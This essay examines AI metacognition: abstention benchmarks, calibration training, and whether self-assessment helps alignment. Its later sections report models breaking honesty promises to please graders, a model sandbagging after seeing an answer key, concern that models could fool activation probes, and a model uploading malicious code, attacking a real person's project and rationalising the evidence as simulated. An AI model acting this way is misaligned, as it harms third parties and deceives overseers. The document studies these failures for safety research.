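The best recent evidence on abstention comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

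Some of the progress since then is hard to explain by added knowledge alone. On an early 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right and had an index of 16, which implies that it got about 40% wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% right but had an index of 33, which implies only about 22% wrong. Google may have added knowledge and caution at the same time, so that newly learned facts made up for right answers lost to abstention. Even so, errors fell by almost half with almost no net loss of right answers, which Yona and colleagues' account would not lead one to expect.

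Scores were much higher by late 2026, but Artificial Analysis had revised the benchmark, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. On the newer leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had an index of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% and did not fully answer the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most 66% right and was wrong on at most about 12%. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the same responses would earn Claude Fable 5.1 about 2 points and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 30, though either model might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

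A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model can judge its own answers. Artificial Analysis also reports how often models answer wrongly, rather than decline, when they fail to give the right answer. On one of its 2026 leaderboards, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get such a low rate by declining almost every question, as System A does under the 75% rule.

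### Whether it takes a brain-like design

The brain-inspired design that comes closest to Kawato's is Luo and Jho (2026), in *Predictive metacognition*. They took their inspiration from the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds to conflicts and errors, and part of their background is a 2018 study of pain that Kawato co-wrote. Unlike the CRMN, their design has been through a test. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-Mini, on 4,000 examples to produce an answer and predict whether it would be right. The training minimised

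L = L(language) + 0.1 × L(confidence)

where the first term penalises poor predictions of the next token and the second penalises confidence that doesn't match the outcome. The second term needs examples that somebody has marked right or wrong, which is the outside teacher that the CRMN was meant to do without.

The gains were small. Llama's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.252 to 0.224, and the correlation between its confidence and its correctness rose from 0.754 to 0.777. A much simpler method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by one constant, which makes every probability more or less extreme. It reduced the original Llama's calibration error to 0.107. But it worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, from 0.138 to 0.211, while Luo and Jho's training improved it to 0.122.

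They present their method as a cure for overconfidence, but their trained Llama had an average confidence of 63% and was right 85% of the time, so most of its remaining calibration error seems to be underconfidence. They also didn't compare it with a model trained on the same examples without the brain-inspired parts, so the improvement could come from the examples alone. Liu and colleagues found only a few other special architectures for metacognition and caution that the evidence for such methods can be limited.

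Ordinary training has worked better, although the gains may not carry over to other subjects or kinds of self-assessment. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training a model to judge its own answers raised its discrimination on a broad academic test from 0.57 to 0.72 (on the same scale as the AUROC) when the training questions came from that test. Training on mathematics or trivia alone raised it only to 0.59. Training on a mixture of all three subjects raised discrimination from 0.67 to 0.75 on unfamiliar medical questions, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on legal ones. Training the model on a different kind of self-assessment left its discrimination on the academic test at 0.57.

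Developers can improve calibration and make abstention more sensible through training, so a brain-like architecture does not appear to be necessary for either, and nobody has shown that one does better. Such a design might still help with transfer, because a separate evaluator that monitored every part of a model could perhaps learn a more general skill than training on particular subjects provides. A fair test would train two models on the same data, one with the evaluator and one without, and compare their discrimination on subjects that were not in the training data.

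Even a good evaluator could miss consistent errors. Catching them requires outside information, such as the results of a web search. Yona and colleagues argue that search makes metacognition more useful, because a model has to decide when to look something up and whether to believe what it finds. Current search agents are poor at this and often search for things they already know. Liu and colleagues describe a probe that improved such decisions, although the probe, not the model itself, made the judgement. Confidence is used here to choose which source to rely on, the same role Kawato gave it in the brain.

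## Whether knowing its own reliability would make an AI aligned

A system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong is easier to rely on for facts, but it is not necessarily aligned. A system can get every fact right and still do something its developers and users never wanted. Kawato has not argued that metacognition would help with alignment, but other researchers have.

### The case for wise machines

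Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, make the fullest case. They start from problems that calculation can't settle, because values conflict or because nobody can list everything that might happen. People handle these problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, which often give different answers. They use metacognition to manage these strategies by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. Choosing between strategies is close to what the CRMN does with modules. But metacognition as Johnson and colleagues describe it covers more than confidence, and includes seeking other people's perspectives and deferring to those who know more.

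They expect an AI with these skills to be more robust, because it would lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations. They also expect it to cooperate better, because it would check what its partners know and can do, and to be safer, because it could anticipate its own failures and recognise risky moments.

Johnson and colleagues extend the argument from accidents to alignment. Any goal that developers write down is likely to be incomplete or to go out of date, and a powerful system that pursues the wrong goal may be hard to stop. People can follow vague instructions because they use common sense to fill in what is missing. The researchers suspect that AI will need common sense "in addition to or perhaps instead of" alignment, partly because people disagree about which values a system should have.

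One of their practical proposals is that a system should pause when its confidence falls below a threshold, then try again or seek an outside check. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that someone tells an AI agent to delete the old customer records, and the agent finds two sets that fit the description. Let G be the value of deleting the right set, L the loss from deleting the wrong one, c the cost of interrupting the user to ask, and q the agent's estimate of the chance that it has picked the wrong set. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever

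q > c / (G + L)

If, for example, G is 10, L is 990 and c is 1, the threshold is 0.1%, so an agent that is 95% sure should ask. Calibration matters because an overconfident agent that estimates a 5% risk as 0.05% would delete the records without asking. Discrimination also matters, because an agent that put the risk at 5% for every task would interrupt the user every time, and the user would probably switch the feature off.

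Brodsky's article for IBM, *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, describes a design along these lines called SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI). A fast solver, such as a language model, answers first, and a separate metacognitive module checks the answer. If the answer falls short, the module asks for a better one or passes the problem to a slower, more rigorous solver. The module can also compare answers with a company's policies or ethical standards. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Brodsky that keeping metacognition separate "puts alignment within reach", since developers can change the standards without retraining the model. In this design, though, the values come from the people who write the standards, and metacognition only makes sure that the system consults those standards.

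### Good judgement and bad goals

The same difficulty appears in the calculation about customer records. The agent's confidence supplies q, but something else has to supply L. An agent that gave no weight to the loss of the wrong records would set L to 0, which raises the threshold from 0.1% to 10%. At a 5% risk it would go ahead without asking, even though its estimate of its own reliability would be exactly as good as the careful agent's.

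The CRMN has the same gap, because it selects modules partly by how well they predict reward, whatever that reward is. A sales robot rewarded for each sale would favour the modules that best predicted which claims made people buy, whether or not the claims were true. Better metacognition would help it sell more. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *AI Awareness*, a review of metacognition and other kinds of awareness. They call such abilities a double-edged sword because the abilities improve reasoning and safety but also raise concerns about misalignment as systems become more capable.

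A defender could reply that the system should be unsure about its goal as well as its facts. If the sales robot put a 20% chance on having misunderstood what the company wanted, it could stop and ask about that too. Many harmful actions could come from a misunderstanding, and a system that noticed the ambiguity would avoid them. But this doesn't help with a system that understands what people want and pursues something else, because uncertainty about people's wishes only restrains a system that already aims to satisfy them.

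Johnson and colleagues have two further answers. The first is to align AI with good strategies rather than with the "right" values, such as a bias toward inaction, in which a system holds back if an action risks harm according to any one of several conflicting norms. But somebody still has to decide which norms count and what qualifies as harm, and those are decisions about values. The second is that people with wiser metacognition tend to care more about the common good. This evidence comes from people, who usually have some concern for others already. Johnson and colleagues themselves note that most theories of wisdom treat such concern as a separate ingredient, so an AI built with metacognition alone may lack it.

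### Confidence that pleases the grader

Even a system with a good sense of its own reliability might not report it honestly. Developers train language models with automated graders that score each output. A model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend, and its behaviour will look the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and present a way to measure it.

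The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies coding tasks that a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

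| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, whether the model did what it had said it would do depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Such a model could score very well on an alignment test, because it would treat the test as another grader to satisfy.

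Højmark and colleagues did not test reports of confidence, so any link to metacognition is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since a grader can reward a confidence rating like any other output. Seeking reward may do no harm on questions with known answers. Under a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, such as the one Kalai and colleagues propose, a model scores best by answering only when it is likely to be right. The risk is greater when the grader can't check the model's estimate, for example of whether a plan is safe or whether the model has understood what the user wanted. A reward-seeking model would then do best by expressing whatever amount of doubt looks good, so it might sound hesitant in a safety test and confident in a customer survey.

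Johnson and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They worry that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons, so they suggest asking a model for both its metacognitive strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. This would make faking harder, but the model also writes the strategy for a grader, so it could fake that too.

### Self-monitoring and concealment

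Probes can get around dishonest reports because they read a model's internal activations rather than its words. This only works if the model can't control what they read. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models could monitor and control some of their own activations, in a version of the neurofeedback that Kawato's group used with people. A model that could do this might be able to make a probe register a level of confidence that didn't reflect how it was going to act.

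Kodai Sato, Hitomi Yanaka and three others organised a research meeting in Tokyo on 5 October 2026, *研究集会「AIとメタ認知」* (2026) ("Research meeting: AI and metacognition"). They wrote that an AI with metacognition would be a major advance, but they too worried that it might hide its internal processes.

They did not explain how, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. To hide something, a system needs to represent it and predict how it will look to others, and self-monitoring could provide the first ability. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from one of Anthropic's reports that shows what this might look like. A model that had gained access to an answer key it wasn't supposed to have deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

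One reply is to build the monitor as a separate component that people can inspect, as IBM does in SOFAI. That would make concealment harder, but it would replace some self-monitoring with ordinary oversight by an outside checker. Avoiding metacognition wouldn't remove the danger either, because a system that misjudges its own situation can mislead its overseers without hiding anything.

### Whether an AI has a self to monitor

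Some speakers at the Tokyo meeting questioned whether current systems have metacognition in the full sense. Sato and Koji Ota argued in their abstract that what researchers now call AI metacognition lacks the concept of self that supports more advanced metacognition in people. In their view, current AI can correct its output but doesn't understand the output as its own or reason from long-term knowledge about itself. If they are right, this could matter for alignment, since keeping a commitment seems to involve treating a past promise as one's own.

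An AI may not need a self just to stop and ask. The agent with the customer records needs an estimate of its error and a rule for using that estimate. Takuya Mizukami made a related point in his abstract, that avoiding hallucinations and other unwanted output doesn't necessarily require a human-like mental capacity.

Katsunori Miyahara criticised the field's tendency to treat metacognition as a process inside an individual. In people, he argued, it also depends on having a body and on relationships with others, so it isn't obvious that building metacognition into individual systems would make AI explainable. His abstract is about explanation, but the criticism applies fairly well to alignment too, because an agent's doubt is of little use if there is nobody to ask, or if the person who answers has no authority to stop the agent. Johnson and colleagues partly agree, since half of their plan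 for safe AI concerns the institutions around it.

The CRMN looks more open to this criticism, because every part of it is inside one brain. However, the abstracts discuss artificial metacognition in general, and none of them, including Miyahara's, mentions Kawato. Takayuki Suzuki's abstract comes closest to Kawato's claim, though the talk was not on the final programme. Suzuki asked whether next-generation AI needs metacognition, since it might have enough computing power to perform well without any.

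### Two studies of Claude Mythos 5

Two studies from autumn 2026 provide evidence on how a model's self-assessment relates to its behaviour. Both focus on Claude Mythos 5, an AI model from Anthropic, and both followed security tests that went wrong.

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined tests in which its models were supposed to break into fictional targets. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

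In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its steps during the incident. The model could read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while working on the task.

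Better self-monitoring might have caught this failure. A system that regularly passed its evidence to a fresh copy of itself would have found a large disagreement between the copy's judgement and its own. The CRMN checks for roughly this kind of mismatch within a module.

Catching the failure may not have changed what the model did. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

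Anthropic also tried something close to the reflective pause that Johnson and colleagues recommend. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of cases. More often, it changed its stated confidence to fit what it was already doing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 1 or 2% at most. Even a 1% risk would be ten times the threshold for asking under the illustrative figures in the customer-records example.

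The model's reports also depended somewhat on the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The effect is small, but it is what one would expect if training had taught the model to say what its overseers want to hear.

The second study came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of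 its earlier work, indicating that the person was real and unconnected with the test.

Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

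A plain statement of the facts stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment but not in AISI's, possibly because the model had read it more recently in Anthropic's. Anthropic found that a reminder about the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more steps since. AISI's clarifications were in a summary at the start of replays that could run for 50 turns.

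A judgement that an action will hurt someone stops a system only if the system gives that harm enough weight. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for this judgement in the middle of its task, the model usually came up with a new excuse. Mythos 5 may also have lacked enough metacognition, which includes acting on one's judgement. It gave its correct answers in separate runs, so it may never have made the same judgement during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model. A system that checked at every step whether its action would hurt someone might do better.

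Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the person was simulated. If training did cause this, a self-monitor trained on the same rewards could pick up the same bias. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. So alignment may also help a model assess itself honestly.
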